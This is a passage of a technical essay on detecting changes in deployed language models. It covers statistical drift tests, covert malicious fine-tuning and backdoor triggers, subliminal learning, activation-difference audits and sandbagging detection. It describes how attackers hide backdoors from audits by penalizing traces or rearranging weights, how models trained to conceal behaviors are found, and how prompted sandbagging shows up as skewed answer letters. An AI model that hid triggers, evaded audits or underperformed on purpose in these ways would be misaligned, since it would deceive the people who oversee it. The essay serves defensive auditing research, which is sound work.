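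On March 4, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers for most tasks, and it told users about the change. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. The tests had detected the drop in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much of a drop its customers would tolerate.

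On March 26, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Claude repeated itself and no longer had access to the reasons for its earlier choices. Code reviews and several kinds of automated tests missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A learned discriminator would probably have missed it too if its prompts all came from short, fresh sessions. A monitor of resource use might have caught it, because Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster than expected.

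On April 16, Anthropic added strict word limits to the system prompt. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. Word counts would have revealed the change immediately but not the harm, because the limits were meant to shorten the text. Detecting the harm required measuring coding quality on many tasks. If the pass rate fell from 80% to 77%, a test would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to detect the drop four times in five. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

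Anthropic reports that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Users complain even when a model has not changed, partly because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, they notice more of its limitations the longer they use it. Investigating every complaint would have exposed the faults sooner, but engineers would also have pursued many problems that did not exist.

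### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service undergoes two harmful changes a year, and a weekly test has 80% power to detect each one and a 5% false positive rate. In an average year, the test catches 1.6 of the changes and raises 2.5 false alarms, so about four alarms in ten are real. If an investigation takes a day and a missed change wastes 20 days of work, the auditor should investigate every alarm. An hourly test with a 1% false positive rate would catch both changes but raise almost 90 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 45 would be real. Investigating every alarm would then take more time than it saved.

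### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Identical requests can give different answers even with the temperature set to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of tokens. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

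A model's computation involves an enormous number of such sums, and the processor may add the numbers in a different order depending on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token wins when two have almost equal scores. Every later token then follows from different text. Chauvin and colleagues cite Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who traced variation between runs to batch size and proposed code whose results do not depend on it.

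Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so answers collected on a quiet night may differ slightly from answers collected at midday. Leshin and colleagues note that this variation and mixed hardware can make it harder to tell an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable.

### Changed settings with the same model

A provider can also alter the instructions or settings that accompany a request. A system prompt is part of the model's input, so changing it changes the probability of every possible answer. Sampling settings change the probabilities directly. If a model chooses among three colors with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1, it chooses the first about 92% of the time at temperature 0.2.

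Miao and colleagues measured how often such changes triggered their multiple-choice test. They applied up to 26 changes to each of four models and ran 100 audits per change, with the service always running the claimed model. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, triggered the test in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5, but they triggered it frequently for some configurations of the other three models. Moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase or JSON answers, triggered it in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Large changes, such as a new persona, always triggered it for GPT-6 Sol, but some never triggered it for Claude or DeepSeek Flash. The apparent size of a change therefore does not reliably predict whether it will trigger the test.

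These are false alarms only for an auditor who wants to know whether the provider swapped the model. A customer may care just as much about changes to the system prompt. The word limits in Claude Code were one such change. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which bad updates or rogue employees changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

### Significant differences that don't matter

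A larger sample makes a test sensitive to smaller differences, including ones too small to matter. If a model's refusal rate rises from 4.0% to 4.1%, a test with 250 answers a month detects the change hardly more often than it raises false alarms. With 610,000 answers a month, it detects the change 80% of the time. A large provider might compare ten million answers from each month. The difference would then be about 11 standard errors, with a p-value far below one in a billion. This shows that the difference is real, but it is still only one extra refusal per thousand requests.

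The auditor can avoid such alarms by choosing a minimum effect size in advance. One method is to compute a 95% confidence interval for the difference and raise an alarm only if the whole interval lies beyond the minimum. The table shows the results for a minimum rise of 1 percentage point.

| Observed refusal rates | Answers per month | Interval for the rise (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
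| 4.0% to 4.1% | 10,000,000 | 0.08 to 0.12 | Real but too small |
| 4% to 10% | 250 | 1.6 to 10.4 | Alarm |
| 4% to 8% | 250 | −0.1 to 8.1 | Collect more answers |

The third row is useful because the result of an ordinary test would be only "not significant", which people often take to mean that nothing happened. The tolerance in Richter and colleagues' behavioral shift auditing serves the same purpose for a whole distribution of scores.

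A minimum effect is easier to choose for a hand-picked feature than for a discriminator. A product team can decide to accept one extra refusal per hundred requests, but it has no similar basis for accepting a classifier accuracy of 52%. That accuracy could reflect either a harmless new habit or dangerous advice in a few percent of answers. An auditor can use a minimum accuracy to filter out trivial differences, but someone still has to read the answers behind a small difference before dismissing it.

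*Test Before You Deploy* warns that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms and that lenient ones may hide serious regressions. It calls for thresholds based on each application's risk, which seems right because an extra refusal matters more in a medical service than in a game.

### Comparing the service with itself

An auditor can measure how much an unchanged service varies by collecting many batches of reference answers at different hours and on different days, then running the test on pairs of those batches. If the test statistic exceeds 0.03 in 5% of these comparisons, the alarm threshold for a 5% false positive rate is 0.03. Chen and colleagues did a small version of this when they repeated the opinion survey on the same version of GPT-3.5.

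An ordinary permutation test doesn't replace this step. Shuffling treats every answer as equally likely to have come from either month. If load or hardware makes answers from the same day slightly more alike than answers from different days, the test will eventually flag an unchanged model. The result is technically correct, because the distributions do differ, but it is useless to anyone looking for an update.

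Calibration takes many batches. To set a threshold that an unchanged service would cross once in 1,000 tests, the auditor needs at least 1,000 comparisons, and comparisons that share a batch are not independent. The auditor also has to assume that the service was working correctly during calibration. An auditor who calibrated a monitor on Claude Sonnet 4 in mid-August 2025 would have treated the routing error as normal.

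Another safeguard is to require that a change last. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, sending each up to five border inputs three times a day. They counted a change only if the average distance from the reference replies stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others may reflect a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no outside confirmation, so the false positive rate is unknown.

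The 0.5 threshold filters out random variation but does little to show whether a change is important, because tiny changes in a model produce large distances on border inputs. The rule would also miss any fault that lasted less than four days.

### Adding up evidence over time

Repeated testing produces false alarms even when each test is calibrated. A Bonferroni correction for a year of weekly tests would require a p-value below 0.001 in a single week, so a small change that persisted for months might never trigger an alarm.

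E-values allow evidence from different weeks to build up. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The gambler's stake in Richter and colleagues' test is one example. An auditor can also turn a p-value $p$ into an e-value with a standard formula,

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}},$$

which averages exactly 1 when all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If each week's p-value comes from fresh data, the auditor can multiply the e-values together and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20.

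| Week | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 28.5 |

The alarm comes in week 5, although that week's p-value is unremarkable. A weekly test at the 5% level would have raised an alarm in week 1, and with a Bonferroni correction it would have raised none.

As in Richter and colleagues' test, the limit of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. A gambler who starts a fair or losing game with a stake of 1 and stops on reaching 20 can reach it in at most one game in 20. Reaching it more often would leave the gambler with more than 1 on average, and no stopping rule can make such a game profitable on average.

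The requirement for fresh data is easy to break. If the auditor compares every week's answers with the same March sample and that sample happens to be unusual, every week will look slightly different from it, and the same chance difference will enter the product many times. The Stability Monitor keeps the same baseline until it raises an alarm, then replaces it with the latest fingerprint. Leshin and colleagues combine the results using e-values but do not give the formula, so it is unclear how they handle this dependence. An auditor can avoid the problem by collecting new reference answers for each test or by using each stored answer only once.

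### A sequential test with a classifier

A learned discriminator can supply the bets by guessing which of two answers to the same prompt is new and which is an unused reference answer. If nothing has changed, the guesses are right half the time, so the bets are fair. The auditor multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda$ after a correct guess and by $1 - \lambda$ after a wrong one, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the stake at risk. After each guess, the auditor can add the pair to the training data.

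This removes the need to hold out some answers permanently, because each pair is used first for testing and then for training. The network in Richter and colleagues' test is trained in the same way, but a classifier could take the full text as input.

If the classifier is right with probability $q$, the best fraction to bet is $\lambda = 2q - 1$, and the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

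$$q\ln(1+\lambda) + (1-q)\ln(1-\lambda)$$

per guess. For a classifier that is right 60% of the time, this is about 0.020, so the stake reaches 20 after roughly 150 guesses. At 55% it takes roughly 600, close to the 620 held-out answers that a single test needs for 80% power. In practice the auditor doesn't know $q$ and must estimate it from earlier guesses, and the classifier needs some pairs before it can do better than chance.

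Long periods without a change can also delay detection. An auditor who keeps betting 20% of the stake on a classifier that performs at chance loses about 2% per guess on average. After six months at 100 guesses a week, the stake would be so small that a real change might take another six months to detect. The auditor can instead divide the original stake into 52 parts and start betting with a new part each week. The 5% limit still holds for the total over the year. A part that starts when the change occurs has to grow 1,040-fold to reach 20 times the original stake, which takes about 350 guesses at 60% accuracy, or three and a half weeks.

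Even 150 guesses may take too long to collect. An auditor who makes 30 comparisons a day would need about five days, and both the corrupted output from Opus in August 2025 and the word limits in Claude Code in April 2026 ended within that time.

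## Covert fine-tuning

Covert malicious fine-tuning, a term from *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), is further training that makes a model unsafe while evading detection. The attacker has a strong incentive to make the model look normal and may know which checks it has to pass, whereas nobody tried to hide the faults in Claude or the flattery in GPT-4o.

Attackers can attempt covert fine-tuning because some companies let customers fine-tune the companies' models on data they upload. The company keeps the original model, so it can collect as many reference answers as it likes. It also knows that the model has changed, since the customer paid for a change. It needs to find out whether the new model does something harmful, but its usual prompts may never trigger the harmful behavior.

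### Spillover and triggers

Fine-tuning alters weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training on one subject can change answers on others. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that learned to write insecure code and became misaligned on many other subjects. General tests can detect these wider changes. Gao and colleagues' position-counting test used a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages to detect that it had been trained on code, and the log probabilities after "x" can reveal a single training step.

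A backdoor is much harder to find because the behavior appears only when a prompt contains its trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small Qwen model to bring up whales whenever a particular string appeared in the prompt. The model mentioned whales in reply to 94% of prompts with the string and 0% of prompts without it. Even an auditor who counted mentions of whales could miss the change without knowing the string.

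### The rare-prompt limit

Suppose the retrained model behaves differently on a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts and exactly like the original on the rest. The auditor draws $N$ prompts at random and runs a test with false positive rate $\alpha$.

The chance that none of the $N$ prompts is affected is $(1-\epsilon)^N$. In that case the answers have the same distribution as the original model's, so the test raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing had changed. Alarms without any affected prompt therefore have a total probability of at most $\alpha$. Every other alarm requires at least one affected prompt in the sample, which has probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$. Adding the two gives

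$$\text{power} \;\le\; \alpha + 1 - (1-\epsilon)^N.$$

If the behavior differs on one prompt in 10,000 and the auditor samples 1,000 prompts, the sample has about a 9.5% chance of including an affected prompt. At a 5% false positive rate, the test's power is therefore at most about 14.5%, and even that would require it to flag a change whenever the sample contains a single affected answer.

The derivation does not depend on the test statistic, so the limit applies equally to word counts, kernels and trained discriminators. Collecting more answers to the same prompts does not raise this limit, because $N$ is the number of prompts. With the 25 prompts in the March and June example, the power would be at most 5.25%, even with a million answers to each.

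*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves an equivalent limit on the total variation distance between the two sets of outputs. By its formula, an auditor needs 2,996 random prompts for a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a trigger that occurs in one in 10,000.

Srivastava shows that adapting each prompt to the earlier answers doesn't help an auditor if the affected prompts are scattered at random. The chance of finding one in $N$ attempts is still at most $N\epsilon$, or 10% in the example. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an attacker could even build a trigger that no efficient black-box test can find. These are worst cases, and real triggers are often words or subjects that somebody might guess.

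A trigger that rarely appears in testing can be common in use, because an attacker who knows it can put it in every request. To detect the trigger before an attack, an auditor has to learn where it might be or find some trace of it in the model's responses to ordinary prompts.

### An agent that chooses its own questions

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide what to examine. This auditing agent could read examples from the training data, request a summary of the whole data set, and query the original and fine-tuned models side by side. It could also run Python code and a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or altered to suit a suspected attack. It ended each audit by giving the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

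The eight adversarial models came from published attacks:

- two that obeyed harmful requests under a particular system prompt
- two that answered harmful requests written in a code
- one with 1% adversarial examples in its training data
- two trained on insecure software, one of them with a trigger
- one trained on number sequences from a misaligned model

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack data sets. The five benign models were trained on two general collections of instructions and answers (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

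Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. With all the tools, the agent detected adversarial fine-tuning 56.2% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates, and the ROC AUC.

| What the agent could do | 0% | 1% | 5% | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the two models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.563 |
| Run the standard benchmark | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 0.761 |
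| Read training examples | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 0.849 |
| Read, question, run an adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 0.865 |
| Use all the tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 0.811 |

The 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate depends heavily on a single audit. Each false positive rate comes from 100 audits of only five benign models, so 1% is one false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be several percent. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. By ROC AUC, auditing with the full set of tools did worse than only reading the training examples.

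Pooling several audits gave steadier results. An agent that reviewed ten audits and then investigated further detected 49.4% of the adversarial fine-tuning with no false positives. A single agent that used the same tools to read examples and question the models detected 5.6%. A single-agent audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average.

The agent forms a hypothesis about what the training data teaches and then writes prompts to test it. By contrast, a fixed list of features measures the same things in every model, and a discriminator can learn a new feature only from answers already collected. In one audit, the agent noticed a string that preceded certain training examples and concluded that the model ignored its safety training whenever a request began with that string. Putting the suspected trigger in every test prompt raises $\epsilon$ from perhaps one in 10,000 to nearly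 1, so a handful of answers is enough to detect the change. Without the training data, the agent had little to base a hypothesis on and detected almost nothing by questioning the models.

The auditor gains this flexibility but loses the statistical guarantee. The auditor can learn how often harmless models receive a risk score of 9 only by auditing many harmless models, because the score is not a p-value. The auditor can test the agent's conclusion on fresh answers, just as they can test a pattern that a discriminator finds. In this case, they would send both models requests with the suspected trigger and compare their refusal rates.

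Prior knowledge may also have helped the agent detect the backdoor, which received some of the highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training probably included documents about "sleeper agents", the best-known backdoored models, so an unfamiliar trigger might be harder to find. They tried and failed to distract the agent with misleading training data, but they expect that a more skilled attacker could succeed.

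Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how well an agent does without seeing the training data. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%. The agent reliably found behaviors that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. These success rates are not comparable with those of Egler and colleagues, because the agent had ten guesses per run and every model had a hidden behavior, so a false positive rate could not be measured.

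### When the training data looks clean

Reading the training data was the agent's most useful single tool, but it can fail completely. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As Feng and colleagues describe the experiment, the experimenters give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it, for example, to love owls, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student often shows the same preference for owls.

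*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that preferred cats. The student chose "cat" in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference, chose it 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

The control also shows that the preference must have left some pattern in the numbers that a reader cannot see. In principle, a discriminator could find that pattern by comparing the uploaded numbers with numbers from the original model, which the company can generate itself. But an honest customer's data would also differ from the model's own output, so the discriminator would flag almost everyone.

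Ten answers from each model would reveal the change in the student if the auditor asked about animals, but even then the choice of feature matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students replied "Qwen" when asked to name their favorite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers, such as short stories. A monitor that scored only the one-word replies would miss those students. A discriminator trained on the stories might detect them, but Feng and colleagues did not train one. They counted mentions of the animal instead.

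A change in the system prompt can hide the preference too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen students to prefer wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. In one configuration, the students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The system prompt had in effect become an unintended trigger. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests under any system prompt that appears in the training data.

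Nief and colleagues conclude from this fragility that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, but Feng and colleagues show that it also occurs with full fine-tuning when the students have far more data. With about 25,800 number sequences, the smallest possible add-on produced a student that named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full fine-tuning. Penalties that keep a model's weights close to the original made the effect stronger, although one might expect them to prevent it.

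Inspecting the training data can sometimes reveal a teacher's preference. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's favorite subject. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference from the remaining answers. Readers can learn much less from number sequences. The model trained on them was the hardest for Egler and colleagues' agent to detect, and when the agent did flag it, this was often because of a suspicious phrase in the prompts rather than the numbers.

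### Traces inside the model

An auditor who has both models can compare their internal activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Let $h_j(x)$ be the original model's activations at token $j$ of text $x$, taken from a middle layer, and $h'_j(x)$ those of the fine-tuned model. The average difference is

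$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x \bigl[h'_j(x) - h_j(x)\bigr],$$

computed for each of the first five tokens. Minder and colleagues translated these differences into the words they most resemble. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated whatever the training had taught. A model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes.

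An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. One of the models was a student from the cat experiment, whose training data contained only numbers. The agent recognized its preference for cats from the activation results without asking any questions.

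Minder and colleagues warn that these models were easy cases. Each had been trained on a single narrow subject, and the researchers believe the traces come from overfitting to it. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces substantially, and the agents did poorly when there were equal amounts of each. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models trained on documents describing the behavior, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

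Later methods try to recover the signal from diluted data. *CANARY* (2026) targets fine-tuning in which only 1% to 5% of the examples are harmful. It passes the difference in activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to filter out changes of style. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, rather than their activations. It runs both models on 1,000 generic texts and counts how often each token is among the 100 whose scores rose most. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution tested, up to two unrelated texts for each training text.

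Kocher and colleagues also applied the method to a model that had 52 false beliefs about which answers AI training rewards and had been further trained to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief. The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they already knew the beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know what to ask about but not what the model believed. The tokens also depended on the texts used. Color words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared when the texts were Spanish or multilingual.

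Backdoors can leave such traces too. Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale model never mentioned whales without its trigger, but on ordinary text it gave whale words slightly higher probabilities than the original model did. This violates the rare-prompt limit's assumption that the two models are identical on all other prompts. An auditor who can see the full probabilities can therefore find the behavior without the trigger, but one who sees only text would need an enormous sample.

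An attacker can remove the trace by penalizing the model for it during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this, and also tried rearranging the model's weights without changing its outputs. The table shows the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 candidates when they compared the altered model with the original.

| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trace penalized | Weights rearranged |
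|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token scores | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |

No method worked against both forms of evasion, so auditors with access to the weights should compare them as well as the outputs or activations. The penalty covered exactly the words used in the comparison, but an attacker who guessed them wrongly might leave some behind. However, the backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, and a smaller share would probably leave a fainter trace in the weights.

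All these comparisons require the original model, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not have it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) builds a substitute by training another public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The substitute learns the suspect model's ordinary computation but is not trained on the trigger, so the two should disagree on a triggered prompt. This method can flag a triggered prompt when someone sends one, but it gives no warning before then.

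### Malicious or merely different

Every honest customer wants fine-tuning to change the model's behavior, so a test for any change would eventually flag them all. For example, a model trained for a whale museum would produce the same whale words as Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor.

Training a control for each backdoor made part of this problem measurable. The control saw the same prompts, including the trigger, but learned to give normal answers. For most of the backdoors, the methods ranked the revealing words high only for the backdoored model. The exception was a backdoor that removed the model's refusals. When this backdoor was trained with LoRA, the comparison ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" as high for the control as for the backdoored model. It had detected that the training was about refusing requests, which was true of both models. A separate search of the weights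 found the trigger for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in their controls, which had learned to recognize it without misbehaving.

Egler and colleagues' agent faced the same difficulty and gave several benign models high risk scores. It mistook the protein data for false medical information. The other high scores are less clearly wrong. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. Training on the Alpaca instructions can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and someone could misuse the insecure code written for teaching. These scores are false positives if the purpose is to catch attackers, but some may be correct if the purpose is to keep unsafe models out of use.

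Even a test that separated attackers from honest customers as well as the agent did would raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are presumably rare. If 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, a test with 56.2% detection and a 1% false positive rate would flag 56 attacks and 999 honest jobs, so about one alarm in 19 would be real. Blocking every flagged job would mostly hurt honest customers, and reviewing them by hand would require a person to read about one in every 95 jobs submitted. Either way, the test would miss 44 attacks.

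## Sandbagging

A company that checks a fine-tuned model for hidden changes can compare it with the original, but an auditor who suspects sandbagging often has no original to use. Suppose a new model answers 40% of a set of questions about dangerous chemistry correctly, and the auditor wants to know whether it could have answered 70%. The auditor has those answers as a test sample but has no clean reference sample, because the model may have underperformed on every chemistry test it has taken, and repeating the test would only enlarge the test sample.

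The auditor needs a substitute. One option is a record of the model's answers from before the sandbagging began, if one exists. Another is to use other models' answers to see which mistakes are normal at a given level of ability. The auditor can also ask the same model the questions in a setting with no signs of a test, or train it further on the task and see whether its score jumps.

Most experiments use models that researchers told or trained to sandbag. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found that models could sandbag when prompted, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). So nobody knows how well the methods below would work on spontaneous sandbagging.

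### Other models as the reference

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They analyzed them with item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

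$$P_{mj} = \sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.

A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a model's pattern of passes and failures is for a model of its ability. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the model passes item $j$ and 0 if it fails. The logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern is

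$$\ell = \sum_j \bigl[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\bigr],$$

and the usual statistic compares it with the value expected at that ability:

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - \mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\ell]}}.$$

A strongly negative value means that the pattern is improbable.

Suppose a model of ability 0 takes three easy items with difficulty −1 and three hard ones with difficulty 1, all with discrimination 2. It should pass each easy item 88% of the time and each hard one 12% of the time. Passing all the easy items and failing all the hard ones has a probability of 47% and gives an $l_z$ of 0.9. The reverse pattern has a probability of about three in a million and gives an $l_z$ of −6.7. Both patterns produce a score of three out of six and the same estimated ability, so a monitor that tracked only the score could not distinguish them.

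Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on 196 requests for help with harmful tasks from the HarmBench benchmark. A model "passes" an item by refusing, so ability here means a tendency to refuse. They used system prompts to tell each model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. A model that follows these instructions looks safer than it is. This is different from hiding a skill, although the statistics are the same.

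Some prompts called for caution everywhere, others only in the category of harm where the model was weakest or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The test flagged a run if its $l_z$ fell in the lowest 10% of values for 171 models without such prompts, which fixes the false positive rate at 10%.

| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
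| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Everywhere | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit caught at least 80% of the selective runs under each of three wordings of the prompt. The lowest rate was eight out of ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so the pooled figures are more reliable.

Person-fit largely missed uniform caution because a model that refuses more of everything answers much like a model that really is stricter. Its estimated ability rises, and its answers fit the new estimate. An auditor with an earlier estimate can detect the change from this rise. Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units on the $\theta$ scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. Checking for this shift with only 40 items flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and using this check together with person-fit caught 94% to 97% of runs of every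 kind.

Using both tests also means more false alarms, since person-fit alone flags one honest model in ten. The larger problem is that the second test relies on an earlier estimate of the model's ability. If the model was already sandbagging when that estimate was recorded, the test will find no shift.

The same data show how much a summary of ability can leave out. A 40-item ability test could separate all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models on at least one benchmark. The two models in each of those 41 pairs still got different results on a median of 1,052 out of about 5,000 items. Such differences can cancel out in a summary, much as accuracy in law and medicine could move in opposite directions without changing the total. Some of the disagreement is noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their requests to the same services, results changed on a median of 2.8%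 of items on a benchmark scored by a classifier and 25% on one scored by similarity to model answers.

An item-by-item comparison can therefore identify a replaced model that has the same overall ability, but it requires stored answers and a measurement of ordinary variation. In a trial on 16 endpoints with 500 items each, it identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It can also detect drift: one endpoint's results on the similarity-scored benchmark differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling.

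### Below-chance scores and favorite letters

Psychologists who assess people suspected of faking memory loss have long looked for scores far below chance, a feature that needs no reference sample. On questions with two options, someone who remembers nothing will guess and be right about half the time. Someone who scores far below half must know many of the answers to avoid them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when a system prompt told them to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance was 10%. The preregistered criterion for success was accuracy significantly below chance in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject. No combination fell below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%.

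Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama-3-8B followed it by favoring certain letters, answering E or F 58% of the time. A model that answered E to everything would still get a tenth of the questions right if the correct answers were spread evenly, so this strategy lowers the score towards chance but not below it. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

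Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers. When the prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy on economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. The psychologists' reasoning was therefore sound, but it relies on the models avoiding correct answers, and the instruction to "deliberately underperform" did not make them do so.

Cacioli noticed the favorite letters only while exploring the data afterwards. Answer-position entropy measures them. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that pick letter $i$, the normalized entropy is

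$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \ln p_i.$$

The normalized entropy of a model's answers is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. A model that picks E half the time and spreads its other answers evenly across the remaining nine letters has an entropy of 0.78.

The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested whether Llama favored particular letters or the answers beside them. Cacioli reran the same 2,000 questions with the options rotated, so that every answer had a new letter. In the original order, the instruction to sandbag lowered the entropy from 0.972 to 0.681, and Llama picked E 51.2% of the time. After the rotation, it picked E 49.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A.

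Llama's results did not meet the stricter criterion that Cacioli had registered in advance. The model kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of individual questions, short of the required 50%. Its preference for E appears across the answers as a group but does not predict individual answers well.

Entropy changed only in Llama, but the other two models again did little sandbagging. Their accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points, compared with 16.3 for Llama, so the result amounts to one success with the one model that complied.

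Cacioli (2026) then varied the instruction, using Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*. The table gives accuracy in percent and entropy for both models.

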